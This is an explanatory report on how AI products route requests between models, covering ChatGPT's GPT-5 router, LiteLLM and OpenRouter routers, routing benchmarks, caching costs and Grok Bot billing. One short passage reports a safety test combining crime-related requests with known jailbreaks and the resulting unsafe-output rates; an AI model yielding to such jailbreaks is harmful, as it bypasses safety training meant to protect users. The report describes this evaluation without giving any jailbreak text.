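The router broke on its first day and was down for at least several hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Altman also said OpenAI was adjusting the point at which a question goes to the reasoning model, so the company evidently thought the router could choose better even when it was working. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on thinking manually.

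Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, according to Fortune (2025). When the answers were bad, they would naturally have blamed the model rather than a router.

OpenAI had also removed its older models, which angered users for a different reason. Willison (2025) noted that the old models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, with no transition period, and that conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Better routing wouldn't have helped this person, because the model they wanted was no longer available.

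OpenAI relented within a week. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from 12 August users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and GPT-4o was available again to all paying users, who could also turn on a longer list of older models. Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5's personality warmer after complaints that it was too reserved.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming.

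The best evidence in the router's favor also comes from that first week. Altman said on 10 August that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took these figures to show how few people had used the old picker to move up from GPT-4o. A router can give a better model to people who don't switch models themselves, even if they don't know the better model exists.

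But the figures cover only the first days, when many people were trying out the new system, and they don't separate the router's choices from manual ones. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could select Thinking themselves, so some of their increase probably came from manual choices.

### Routing for safety

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing the router for another purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT might switch models when a chat turned to sensitive or emotional topics. The switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, but it could affect people who had deliberately selected GPT-4o, and some of them objected strongly. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked, which was less than Altman's promise in August had suggested.

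The two GPT-5 models differed in safety. In one test, OpenAI combined requests about nonviolent crime with known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. GPT-5 Thinking produced unsafe output 0.5% of the time and the fast model 6.6%. The test didn't cover emotional distress, but the difference means that a router choosing between the models for speed also changed the level of protection.

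On 3 October OpenAI updated the fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, and reported that it now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT therefore started sending conversations that showed distress to Instant, which could reply faster.

### The end of automatic switching

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. After that, they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's stated reason, "To maximize choice", isn't convincing, because OpenAI wrote in the same note that users could "still" select Thinking, so the change removed an option without adding one.

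Cost is a more likely reason. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to it, and free users pay no subscription fees to cover the cost of longer reasoning. If 100 million free users open ChatGPT in a day, an increase from 1% to 7% means six million more people using a reasoning model. OpenAI gave no figures for cost or delay in its announcement, so the size of the saving is unknown.

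Speed probably mattered too. Some paying users found GPT-5 Thinking too slow, so in September 2025 OpenAI gave them a control for thinking time and made a shorter time the default. It shortened the default again in January 2026 after observing that people preferred faster responses. These users had mostly chosen to wait, so free users whose questions went to the reasoning model automatically may well have been less patient. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that a slower answer is often a better one.

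The January change also shortened the thinking time on the "Extended" setting by mistake, and OpenAI didn't restore it until 4 February. For 25 days, people who chose Extended got less thinking than before, which shows that a manual control depends on how the company defines each setting.

Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months, though it became less prominent. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the main list of models to a configuration menu. In June it became a setting that allowed Instant to move up to Medium, the lowest of the new thinking levels. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes a further control for some business customers. An administrator could make Auto send reasoning requests to a smaller model that used no credits, while employees could still select the full model manually.

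On 14 September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users between models, except for safety, and gave no reason for the change. Musk announced Grok Bot's routing about three weeks later.

### How ChatGPT chooses a model in late 2026

ChatGPT users now mostly choose how much the model should think themselves. The table shows the options in ordinary chats, based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and the release notes.

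| Plan | What the user can choose | Automatic extra thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Standard reply, or Think for harder questions | Removed in December 2025 |
| Plus | Instant, Medium or High | Removed in September 2026 |
| Pro | The same, plus Extra High and Pro models | Removed in September 2026 |
| Business | The same as Pro | Available as a setting |

Most of these options change the effort, not the model. When a subscriber selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6.2 is taking over those levels as it reaches more accounts. Only the Pro level still requires a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, whether or not they press Think. (OpenAI's October release notes call it GPT-6 Luna, but its later help page calls it GPT-5.6 Luna.) This arrangement is close to the single model OpenAI planned in 2025.

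ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. It switches subscribers to the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 at Medium when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which responds to common factual questions more quickly when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. These replies don't use the user's past chats, and people can turn the feature off. Both mechanisms make responses cheaper or faster, unlike the switching that OpenAI withdrew, which made them slower and more expensive.

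The Business setting is an exception. It lets ChatGPT think for longer while the user has Instant selected, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that this can use up the reasoning allowance.

### One supplier or several

OpenAI made all the models its router could choose, so it could combine them and stop routing. SpaceX can't do the same with Claude and Grok. As long as SpaceX promises Grok Bot users the best model from several companies, Grok Bot needs a way to choose between them. SpaceX could simplify that choice by using one strong model for nearly everything, as a Grok Bot team member described in October.

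GPT-4o's users noticed a change in personality even though the same company made the old and new models. Grok Bot's users may notice a bigger change if a Bot switches between Claude and Grok, since different companies trained them. A Bot also keeps the same name and job, so the change could feel like a colleague suddenly writing in a different voice. SpaceX could reduce the problem by using one model for all of a Bot's messages to its user and switching models only for background work.

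Both products probably face similar pressure to save money, given Musk's complaint about Grok Bot's serving costs. If SpaceX responded by sending more work to cheaper models, its customers would find the change harder to detect than ChatGPT users did, because OpenAI announced its change in public release notes and SpaceX no longer shows which model ran.

### Chat replies and long jobs

Delay is the part of ChatGPT's experience that applies least to Grok Bot. Someone waiting for a chat reply notices an extra 30 seconds, but a Bot preparing a sales report overnight can take another ten minutes without bothering anyone. SpaceX therefore has less reason than OpenAI had to favor a fast model for most background work, although speed still matters in live voice conversations.

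Errors matter more in a long job than in a single chat reply. Suppose a strong model gets each step right 99% of the time and a weaker one 97%. Few people would notice the difference in one reply. Over 20 steps, if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the strong model completes 82% of jobs without a mistake and the weaker one only 54%.

An early mistake can also spoil good work later. Suppose a Bot is arranging a trip to a trade fair, and the router gives the first step, finding the dates, to a small model because looking up a date is easy. The small model takes last year's dates from an old web page, and a stronger model then books flights and a hotel for the wrong week. In a chat, the user would see the date and could question it before anything was booked. A router for agents should therefore account for both how difficult a step is and how much later work depends on it.

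OpenAI chose a simpler design for its own agents, called dots, which it introduced on 29 September 2026. Much like Bots, dots keep working between conversations and have their own cloud computers. OpenAI names a single model behind them, GPT-6 Astra, and doesn't mention a router. Dots may still pass some work to other models, but OpenAI evidently didn't think it had to offer automatic model choice to sell an always-on agent.

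### Overriding the choice

ChatGPT's users could always override the router to some extent. Paying subscribers had a picker from the first day, and free users could still select Thinking after automatic switching ended. Grok Bot has no model picker, so a user who gets a poor result can only rephrase the request or ask the Bot to try again. Writing "think hard about this" might help, but SpaceX hasn't said whether its router responds to such phrases.

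Without that control, SpaceX also has less information about whether its router chose well. OpenAI's router learned partly from people switching models, and switching after a bad answer is a fairly direct sign that the first choice was wrong. SpaceX has to rely on less direct signs, such as edits to a draft.

SpaceX could add an override without bringing back a list of models. ChatGPT's current controls mostly let users choose how much thinking a question gets, which they can do without knowing how Sol differs from Luna. A similar setting in Grok Bot could let a user mark a contract review as important and a restaurant booking as routine. SpaceX could still change suppliers, and its router could account for how much a mistake would matter to the user, which is hard to tell from the request alone.

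## Routers sold to developers, and independent tests of routing

Companies that build their own AI products can get a ready-made router from a supplier. Developers want to know how a router works before they build on it, so suppliers publish the kinds of settings and thresholds that SpaceX does not disclose. Researchers have tested some of these routers and reported less favorable results than the suppliers did.

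### LiteLLM's four tiers

LiteLLM is a gateway, software that a company runs between its applications and the models they call. With its Auto Router, an application calls one model name and the router chooses among models that an administrator has selected, according to LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]*. The administrator assigns these models to four tiers: simple, medium, complex and reasoning. In one example from LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing*, the simple tier uses GPT-6 Luna and the reasoning tier uses Claude Opus 5.

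By default, a heuristic (a fixed set of scoring rules) picks the tier in under a millisecond, without calling a model. It scores seven features of the request and adds them up using these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Code words, such as "function" or "database" | 0.30 |
| Reasoning phrases, such as "step by step" | 0.25 |
| Technical terms, such as "encryption" | 0.25 |
| Length, if under 15 or over 400 tokens | 0.10 |
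| Simple phrases, such as "what is", and greetings | 0.05 |
| Sequences, such as "first" followed by "then" | 0.03 |
| Several question marks | 0.02 |

Scores of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60 separate the four tiers. A request with two reasoning phrases goes to the top tier whatever its total score. Shortness and simple phrases lower a request's score, so in one sample log a seven-token question containing "what is" scores −0.15.

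These rules are predictable and take little compute, but they depend on vocabulary. "Should we close the Leeds office?" would go to the cheapest model because it is short and has no code words or technical terms.

An administrator can have a small language model choose the tier instead, with the heuristic as a backup if the model fails or takes too long. This typically adds about 0.6 seconds. LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* describes a test of 80 invented requests in which a specialized classifier called JEV took 0.13 seconds and chose the expected tier 95% of the time, while Claude Haiku took 0.69 seconds and chose it 74% of the time. Nobody outside the test had reviewed the expected tiers.

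The administrator can also rewrite the model's instructions so that it sorts requests by something other than difficulty. LiteLLM suggests sorting by how sensitive the data is, or by whether a request needs vision, audio or images. The second option is similar to how Musk said Grok Bot chooses by medium.

### Why "do it" needs its context

A user might ask an agent to plan a new checkout for an online shop, read the plan and reply "do it". That reply may start hours of work, but a router that reads only the latest message will treat it as a short, simple request. It will choose the cheapest model, so a weak model would carry out a plan that a strong one wrote.

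LiteLLM looks for the last message a person wrote and ignores the results of tool calls. It also gives its model-based classifier up to three earlier user messages as background. Scoring the whole request could put very different jobs in the same tier, because an agent's request can include 40,000 tokens of standing instructions that are the same whether the user wants to fix a typo or rebuild the login system.

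Tin Lo, an engineer at LiteLLM, measured the effect of those earlier messages in *Auto Router v1.97*, using 5,600 calls to a GPT-5.4 mini classifier that saw between zero and ten of them. On 36 follow-ups that made sense only with the history, the classifier chose the expected tier 14% of the time with no earlier messages, 47% with one and 78% with two. Including more than two made no further difference.

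The jump from 14% to 78% applies to a narrow group of messages, and in a broader set of real conversations, agreement rose from 84% to 92%. Lo also points out that the expected tiers assumed a short reply is as difficult as the work it approves, which favors a classifier that reads the history. That assumption seems right for "do it", but the test measured only the choice of tier, and no model did the work.

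Better classification can also increase costs. Lo estimated that including the history would raise the cost of routed requests in the short-reply conversations from $2.87 to about $6.50 per 1,000, because the router would stop sending large jobs to the cheapest model.

The heuristic can't use this background, so it still evaluates "do it" by those two words alone. The model-based classifier doesn't receive the agent's own messages by default, so if the agent warns that a plan is complex and the user answers "yes", the classifier doesn't receive the warning. Administrators can include the agent's messages, but LiteLLM leaves this option off because it changes what customers spend and sends more text to the classifier's supplier.

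Grok Bot's users probably send many messages like this, since Bots have long conversations and ask for approval. SpaceX hasn't disclosed how much of a conversation its router reads.

### Moving a stuck task up a tier

A router can also correct its choice when a model shows signs of trouble. Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes a LiteLLM rule for when a cheap model keeps making the same tool call while the user's last message still looks easy. The router checks the last six tool calls and moves the request up one tier if the newest call has occurred or failed at least three times among them.

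The rule depends on the newest call so that it ignores a problem the agent has already solved. If an agent tries one command three times and then finds another way, the failures are still among the last six calls, but the newest call is different, so the task stays where it is. The router repeats the check at each request, so a task moves back down once it no longer looks stuck.

This catches loops and repeated errors. It wouldn't catch a Bot that enters the wrong delivery address, because that takes only one successful call. The weaker model also gets the task back as soon as the stronger one has broken the loop, and could get stuck again. NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing* avoids this by keeping a session on the strong model once it has moved there, but that costs more. NVIDIA advises against its method for single requests, where there is no earlier work to judge. LiteLLM's rule is off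 by default, and Khalil reports no test of whether it helps.

### What LiteLLM's savings measure

LiteLLM compared its heuristic with sending everything to Claude Opus 5. The router could choose Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

| Test | Size | Saving | Quality with the router and with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated general chat | 12,000 conversations | 64.9% | Not measured |
| Simulated developer chat | 2,056 conversations | 65.4% | Not measured |
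| Simulated chat with much code in the prompts | 993 conversations | 20.0% | Not measured |
| Six public benchmarks, run live | 220 prompts | 40.4% | 91.8% and 94.5% passed |
| RouterArena's questions | 8,399 questions | 74.5% | 68.6% and 78.5% correct |

The simulations show what the router would have spent, but nobody checked the answers. Any router can save money by choosing cheaper models, so a saving is hard to interpret without a measure of answer quality.

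Routing saved much less on the code-heavy conversations because the heuristic sent 53% of them to Opus, compared with 10% of general chat. The live test showed a similar gap: the router saved 81% on school mathematics problems but 21% on repairs to real software projects, which also cost far more per prompt. For an agent that mostly works in long files, 20% is probably a better estimate of the savings than 65%.

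LiteLLM describes the RouterArena result as 87.3% of Opus's quality. The share of wrong answers rose from 21.5% with Opus to 31.4% with the router, an increase of almost half.

Lo's *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment* covers four months of a customer's live traffic, with 272,876 requests from more than 450 people. Lo calculated the saving by comparing the customer's bill with an estimate of what the same tokens would have cost on the top models. Lo writes that 95% of requests never needed a top model, but the data show only that the router didn't send them to one. The saving grew from 43% in the first full month to 61% in August as the customer adjusted the tiers. Without a quality measure, it's impossible to tell whether that growth came from good tuning or a gradual move to weaker models.

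In a smaller test on LiteLLM's own traffic, a model compared unlabeled answers from the router and the current model. According to LiteLLM, 78.3% of the 143 comparisons were ties, the router won 9.8% and the current model won 11.9%. That is 14 wins and 17 losses for the router, so any loss of quality on this traffic was small.

### A test the rules failed

LiteLLM has also published an unfavorable result, in its *Auto Routing Benchmark*. Three Gemini models each answered the same 300 prompts, and every routing strategy chose from those answers. A model from another company compared the chosen answers with the most expensive model's, with a score of 50% meaning equal quality. A second measure used 90 questions, all with known correct answers.

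| Strategy | Score against the most expensive model | Saving | Correct out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most expensive model | 50.0% | None | 82 |
| Router that matches by meaning | 46.8% | 58.2% | 82 |
| Always the cheapest model | 43.7% | 97.4% | 81 |
| Heuristic, after tuning | 41.5% | 58.3% | 71 |
| Random assignment | 39.2% | 59.4% | 68 |

The random assignment sent each model as many prompts as the tuned heuristic did, but picked which prompts at random. The heuristic led by 2.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The router that matches by meaning, which compares each prompt with labeled examples, clearly beat the random assignment.

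Always using the cheapest model beat the heuristic on every measure at about a sixteenth of the cost. The heuristic sent most prompts to the middle model, which gave worse answers than the cheapest one and cost 14 times as much. The middle model cost this much despite its reasonable list price because it generated far more hidden reasoning than the most expensive model. A company should therefore test its models before tuning a router to choose between them.

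The heuristic's score also failed to predict which prompts the cheap model would get wrong. Code-related words and reasoning phrases indicate the type of prompt, not how hard it is for a particular model. LiteLLM used only 300 prompts and one family of models in this test, so the ranking could change with other models.

### OpenRouter and Not Diamond

OpenRouter, which resells models from many companies, offers a router that chooses from its catalog. It is closer to Grok Bot's router than LiteLLM is, because OpenRouter can choose both the pool of models and the model for each request. But customers can restrict the pool, and the response includes the name of the model that produced it.

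Until August 2026, a company called Not Diamond chose the model for OpenRouter's router. A June version of OpenRouter's *Auto Router* describes a setting that runs from 0 (the best quality at any price) to 10 (the lowest cost). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* lists the savings the sellers claim, which are around 30% for Not Diamond's choice of coding models and 20% to 25% for a competitor, Factory Router.

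OpenRouter then switched to a method based on its customers' spending. According to OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market*, a classifier sorts each prompt into one of about 30 task types, such as debugging or customer support. The router looks up which models customers spent the most on for that task type in the past seven days and picks one that fits the customer's cost setting.

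People who spend their own money have a reason to choose well, and new models appear in the ranking within days. But spending also reflects price. If two models do the same amount of work and one costs ten times as much, the more expensive one receives ten times the spending. Choosing within price bands reduces this problem. Customers may also stay with a model out of habit.

OpenRouter tested its new router against the old one. At the default settings, the new router scored 85.2% on a knowledge test for $141, and the old one scored 86.6% for $393. On research questions, the new router scored 62.9% against the old one's 43.2%, but cost nearly twice as much. The old router's highest-quality setting scored 2.4% on questions about software projects, while its default setting scored 30.4%. OpenRouter doesn't explain this, but some customers who asked for the best quality evidently got much worse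 results. The comparison includes no single model, so it can't show whether either router was better than using one good model throughout.

By December, OpenRouter had changed the method again. OpenRouter says a fast model now rates each request, and the router weighs that rating against benchmark results, current prices and the state of the cache. The company also promises that the November version of its *Auto Router* will keep the same model while an agent's work is going well, and change the model or its reasoning effort when the agent gets stuck. Customers can see which models the router considered and why it picked the one it did.

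### The oracle

Researchers measure routers against an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will succeed and always picks the cheapest of them. Suppose three models cost 1, 5 and 20 cents per question. All three can answer the first question, but only the 5-cent model can answer the second. The oracle gets both right for 6 cents, while using the 20-cent model for both costs 40 cents and gets one right.

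To calculate the oracle's score, researchers need every model's answer to every question. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provided an early collection of more than 405,000 recorded results. Two larger studies have since tested commercial routers as well.

*RouterArena*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues at Rice University (2025), tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. All of them fell short of the oracle, mainly because they used expensive models for questions that cheap ones could answer. One of the more accurate routers reached about 77% of the accuracy possible with its models, at nearly five times the oracle's cost. Two others did better on cost, saving roughly 35% compared with their own best model while losing less than 2% in accuracy.

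Commercial routers weren't reliably better than free ones. Microsoft's Azure router came first overall, while Not Diamond came last because it often picked expensive models. It ranked eighth on the measure that combines only accuracy and cost. The rankings partly reflect which models each router could choose from, since these differed.

Many routers changed their choice when Lu and colleagues reworded a question or added typing errors. If Grok Bot's router has the same weakness, a user who rephrases a request after a poor answer may get a different model without knowing it.

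The second study, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of unequal pools for most of its routers. It collected results from 33 models on 21 sets of tasks. It tested ten routing methods in two settings, one with 20 small models of similar size and one with 13 leading models at very different prices. It compared the routers with the oracle, random choice and the best single model, which was GPT-5 in the second setting.

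In that test, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. These figures come from each router's most favorable setting, and one router had 101 settings. A customer who has to choose a setting in advance might therefore gain less. Several routers didn't beat GPT-5 at all.

In one test, OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though it could choose GPT-5. The test predates the August redesign, so it doesn't apply to the current router. By June 2026 OpenRouter's default setting favored low cost, and if it already did during the test, that would explain part of the result.

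### Learned routers and simple rules

Elaborate routers had little advantage over simple ones. One of the best methods, Avengers, sorts questions into 64 groups by similarity and uses whichever model did best on each group, without training a neural network. With small models, it performed about as well as the leading trained routers. All of these methods came close to a rule that picks one model for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit may come from broad distinctions, such as telling mathematics from code.

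The leading models' scores point the same way. If a router had simply used the best model for each of the ten sets of tasks, its average would have been about 4.9% higher than GPT-5's, slightly more than the best router's gain. That rule has the benefit of hindsight, but it needs only to recognize the kind of task. (Some of the researchers also developed Avengers and its successor, Avengers-Pro, which had the best balance of accuracy and cost in the study. Others can check the comparison, since the data are public.)

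The routers did worst on questions that few models could answer. For about 12% of the small-model questions, at most three of the 20 models had the right answer. The Avengers router got 24.6% of these right, modestly better than picking a model at random, which would have got at most 15%.

The gap to the oracle also exaggerates how much a router could improve. If 20 models guess independently on a question with ten options, there is an 88% chance that at least one guesses correctly. The oracle gets credit for picking that model, though no real router could predict which model would guess correctly.

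Choosing the models well helped more than enlarging the pool. Adding models to a very small pool raised the oracle's score considerably, but adding more after that made little difference. SpaceX may therefore need only a few text suppliers, provided their models are good at different things.

### Tests on tasks of many steps

Most of these benchmarks test single answers, while a Bot may need dozens of steps. Li and colleagues included two sets of agent tasks. SWE-Bench involves repairing real software, and τ²-Bench involves using tools while serving a simulated customer. GPT-5 scored highest on τ²-Bench, at 70%, but scored only 16% on SWE-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 35%. SWE-Bench alone accounts for more than half of the 4.9% gain from choosing a model by kind of task. All these models are now old, but the difference shows why a product might use models from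 more than one supplier.

Speed varied even between models of similar quality and cost. On τ²-Bench, GLM-4.6 took an estimated 32 seconds and a Qwen model 262 seconds, a difference that would matter for a Bot on a phone call.

The researchers recorded each model's attempt at a whole task, so a router in their study could choose only once per task. A test by the supplier LiteLLM is more relevant to switching models partway through a task. It compared eight setups on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works at a command line on jobs such as recovering a password or modernizing an old COBOL program.

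| Setup | Solved out of 21 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 only | 16 | $19.74 |
| Router with GPT-5.4 mini, latest message only | 16 | $14.34 |
| Router with GPT-4o mini, last three user messages | 16 | $18.58 |
| Router with GPT-4o mini, latest message only | 14 | $12.86 |
| Router with GPT-4o mini, last six messages from both sides | 13 | $17.23 |
| Router with the heuristic | 14 | $11.11 |
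| Sonnet 5 only | 12 | $9.76 |
| Haiku 4.5 only | 7 | $4.24 |

The best router solved as many tasks as Opus for 27% less, including the cost of the classifier and cache misses. But the test had only 21 tasks, and a system that usually solves 16 could easily solve 14 or 18 on another run. That is too few tasks to show whether the router was as good as Opus, or whether reading more messages helped. The tasks are also a poor test of messages like "do it", because nobody replies to the agent during them.

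LiteLLM's newer heuristic has a similar problem. It estimates each tier's chance of success from graded answers to earlier requests, then picks the cheapest tier with at least a 75% chance. If the four estimates are 60%, 72%, 72% and 91%, the request goes to the top tier. Unlike Cursor's Compass, the heuristic predicts success separately for each tier.

Lo's *Introducing AutoRouter Heuristic v2* reports that the new version cut the cost per solved task by 45%, from $1.28 to $0.70. Each version ran once on the same 21 tasks, and the new one solved 14 and the old one 11. Lo calls the difference "suggestive, not conclusive" and notes that the old version had solved 12 or 13 in two earlier runs. In the eight-way comparison, LiteLLM's heuristic solved 14, at $0.79 per solved task. Compared with that run, which had a slightly different setup, the new version's cost per solved task is only about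 11% lower.

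## What routing does to the cost of an agent

Sending part of an agent's work to a cheaper model saves less than you would expect from the list prices, because an agent mostly rereads text that the provider has already cached. At current prices, a router that switches back and forth between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 during one job can cost more than using Opus throughout. Grok Bot's customers mostly don't see these prices. They have a plan with a weekly allowance, and many of their complaints are about what happens when it runs out.

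### Token prices

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, which matches the October reports. Grok 4.7 costs $2 and $6, according to SpaceXSI's *Key Information*, last updated on 10 October. The table also gives prices for cached text and includes Claude Haiku 5.5 as an example of a small, cheap model, though no public source connects Haiku with Grok Bot.

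| Price per million tokens | Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $4.00 | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| New input, stored in the cache for five minutes | $5.00 | No separate charge | $0.125 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Output | $20.00 | $6.00 | $0.50 |

Grok's prices double for the whole request once the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. Haiku's rise fivefold above 100,000.

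### A job of 50 steps

Suppose a Bot takes 50 steps to research competitors' prices and write a report. At each step, the model reads 40,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Without caching, the job costs $9.00 on Opus and $4.30 on Grok. Running 35 steps on Grok and 15 on Opus costs $5.71, about 37% less than Opus alone.

Caching narrows the cost gap between the two models. Assume that at each step 37,000 of the tokens repeat earlier text and 3,000 are new, such as a web page the Bot has just opened. (A real conversation would grow, but a constant size keeps the sums simple.) A step then costs 4.2 cents on Opus and 3.1 cents on Grok. The whole job costs $2.30 on Opus and $1.58 on Grok, a gap of 72 cents instead of $4.70.

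Now let the router switch models during the job. The table assumes a full cache miss at every switch.

| How the router divides the 50 steps | With Grok 4.7 as the cheaper model | With Haiku 5.5 as the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| All on Opus 5.5 | $2.30 | $2.30 |
| All on the cheaper model | $1.58 | $0.07 |
| 35 on the cheaper model, then 15 on Opus (one switch) | $1.94 | $0.86 |
| The same split in two rounds (three switches) | $2.17 | $1.04 |
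| The same split in three rounds (five switches) | $2.40 | $1.23 |
| The same split in five rounds (nine switches) | $2.87 | $1.59 |

With Grok, one switch saves 16% compared with running the whole job on Opus, and three switches save 6%. Five switches make the job cost 5% more.

Switching from Opus to Grok and back adds about 23 cents in cache misses, most of it on the return to Opus, while each step on Grok saves only 1.2 cents. The router therefore has to stay on Grok for about 20 steps to recover the cost of switching. With Haiku instead of Grok, five steps are enough. A router can switch often and still save money if one of the models is very small, but not if both are large.

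These calculations assume the worst case. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes after its last use, so if a router returns to Opus within that time, Anthropic charges the higher price only for text added in the meantime. Cursor's and LiteLLM's routers also saved money in tests that accounted for cache misses.

An agent can also lose its cache without switching models. *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026) drew attention to complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A member of the Claude Code team replied that users who returned to a long session after more than an hour often had a full cache miss, because the cache lasted one hour. A Bot whose routine runs every few hours probably has the same problem. Such a pause is the cheapest time to change models, because staying with the same model would also incur the cost of the full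 text.

### When Grok costs more than Opus

Cached text costs two and a half times as much on Grok 4.7 as on Opus 5.5, so Grok isn't always cheaper. A small step late in a long conversation, with 150,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new input tokens and 500 output tokens, costs 4.5 cents on Opus and 8 cents on Grok. If the cached text grows to 210,000 tokens, Grok's higher rates apply, and the same step costs less than 6 cents on Opus and 22 cents on Grok.

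A router built on the assumption that Grok is cheaper than Opus would send the easy step to Grok to save money, but this would cost more than using Opus.

SpaceXSI charges double the standard rates for Grok 4.7 Fast, which is the same model on faster hardware. At those rates, the 50-step job would cost $3.16. SpaceXSI offers this variant only in Cursor and Grok Build. One Grok Bot customer's August usage records listed a fast version of Grok 4.6, but it's unclear whether Grok Bot uses the fast version of 4.7.

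Per-token prices also don't show how many tokens each model needs for a task. APIYI, a reseller of AI models, warns that Grok 4.7 uses more output tokens per task than Grok 4.6. In its July tests of earlier Grok models, one short answer had 30 visible tokens, but the bill was for 586 because the model had reasoned before replying. Anthropic notes that its recent models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. A fair comparison would run the same tasks on both models and compare the bills.

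For jobs that involve media, the choice of language model may hardly affect the cost. SpaceXSI charges developers $0.14 per second for 720p video from its Imagine 1.5 model, so the 30 seconds of video for the bicycle shop would cost $4.20, nearly twice as much as the 50-step job on Opus. The lite version would make the video for $0.90.

### Redoing a failed job

If Grok fails at the 50-step job and Opus has to redo it, the two attempts together cost $3.88. Trying Grok first is cheaper on average only if it fails less than 31% of the time. Without caching, the limit would be 52%. Caching lowers the limit because it reduces the saving from a success by more than it reduces the cost of a repeat.

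The limit depends heavily on when someone notices the failure. If the Bot is visibly stuck after 25 steps, the router can stop using Grok at that point, and the limit rises to 47%. If a person paid $30 an hour has to spend five minutes finding the mistake and restarting the job, the limit falls to 15%.

If tokens were the only cost, Haiku would be worth trying first even if it failed 95% of the time. Including the cost of the same five minutes of a person's time lowers the maximum acceptable failure rate to 46%.

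### What Grok Bot's customers pay for

Grok Bot has two billing systems. On 12 October, five days after Musk's announcement, SpaceX's AI business introduced a plan that combines Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium (SpaceXSI, *Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026). Existing customers can keep their older plans.

| | The X Subscription | Older Cursor plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with Grok Bot | Premium ($30 a month), Super ($100) and Ultra ($200) | Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams, with Enterprise by arrangement |
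| Included usage | One weekly pool for Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps | A weekly allowance for Grok Bot alone |
| After it runs out | Prepaid credit | Promotional credits, then on-demand usage if enabled |
| Cap on extra spending | Monthly additional usage limit | On-demand monthly limit |
| Cloud Agents a Bot starts | Same pool for Grok models, extra charge for outside models | Cursor allowance |

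A Bot shares one pool of usage with coding and chat, so a busy week for the Bot leaves less for them, but the Bot can also use whatever its owner doesn't use elsewhere. Larger plans give more usage per dollar. Ultra costs 6.7 times as much as Premium but includes 12.5 times as much usage.

According to SpaceXSI's announcement, the pool covers Grok models, and outside models used in Cursor are billed separately at list prices. Cursor's *Plans and billing* says Grok Bot usage comes from the same pool and makes no exception for Claude. A customer who picks Claude Opus for their own coding therefore pays extra, while a Bot that runs on Opus apparently uses the pool.

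On the older plans, customers can get Grok Bot usage by linking a SuperGrok or X Premium+ subscription. If their Cursor plan also includes usage, Grok Bot applies the larger of the two amounts rather than adding them. The link is permanent, so someone who connects the wrong Cursor account can't move it.

A Bot that passes the on-demand monthly limit while working can finish its run before on-demand usage ends. Cursor doesn't state a maximum for the overrun. The 50-step job would exceed the limit by a few dollars at most, but a weekend-long task could presumably exceed it by much more.

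### Complaints about unexpected charges

The customer who started the thread *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand* used up the weekly allowance, kept working and saw no notice that paid usage had begun. They found out from Cursor's dashboard, which combined charges from Grok Bot and Cursor's other products into a single total.

A Cursor employee replied that this was "working as intended", passed on the requests for a warning and a breakdown by product, and gave no date for either. The employee first advised setting the on-demand limit to $0, but corrected this after a follow-up question. Grok Bot spends referral and promotional credits before on-demand money, so a $0 limit doesn't protect them. The employee wrote that the only reliable way to protect the credits was to watch the weekly meter and pause the Bot as it approached 100%, but nobody can do that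 for a Bot that works overnight.

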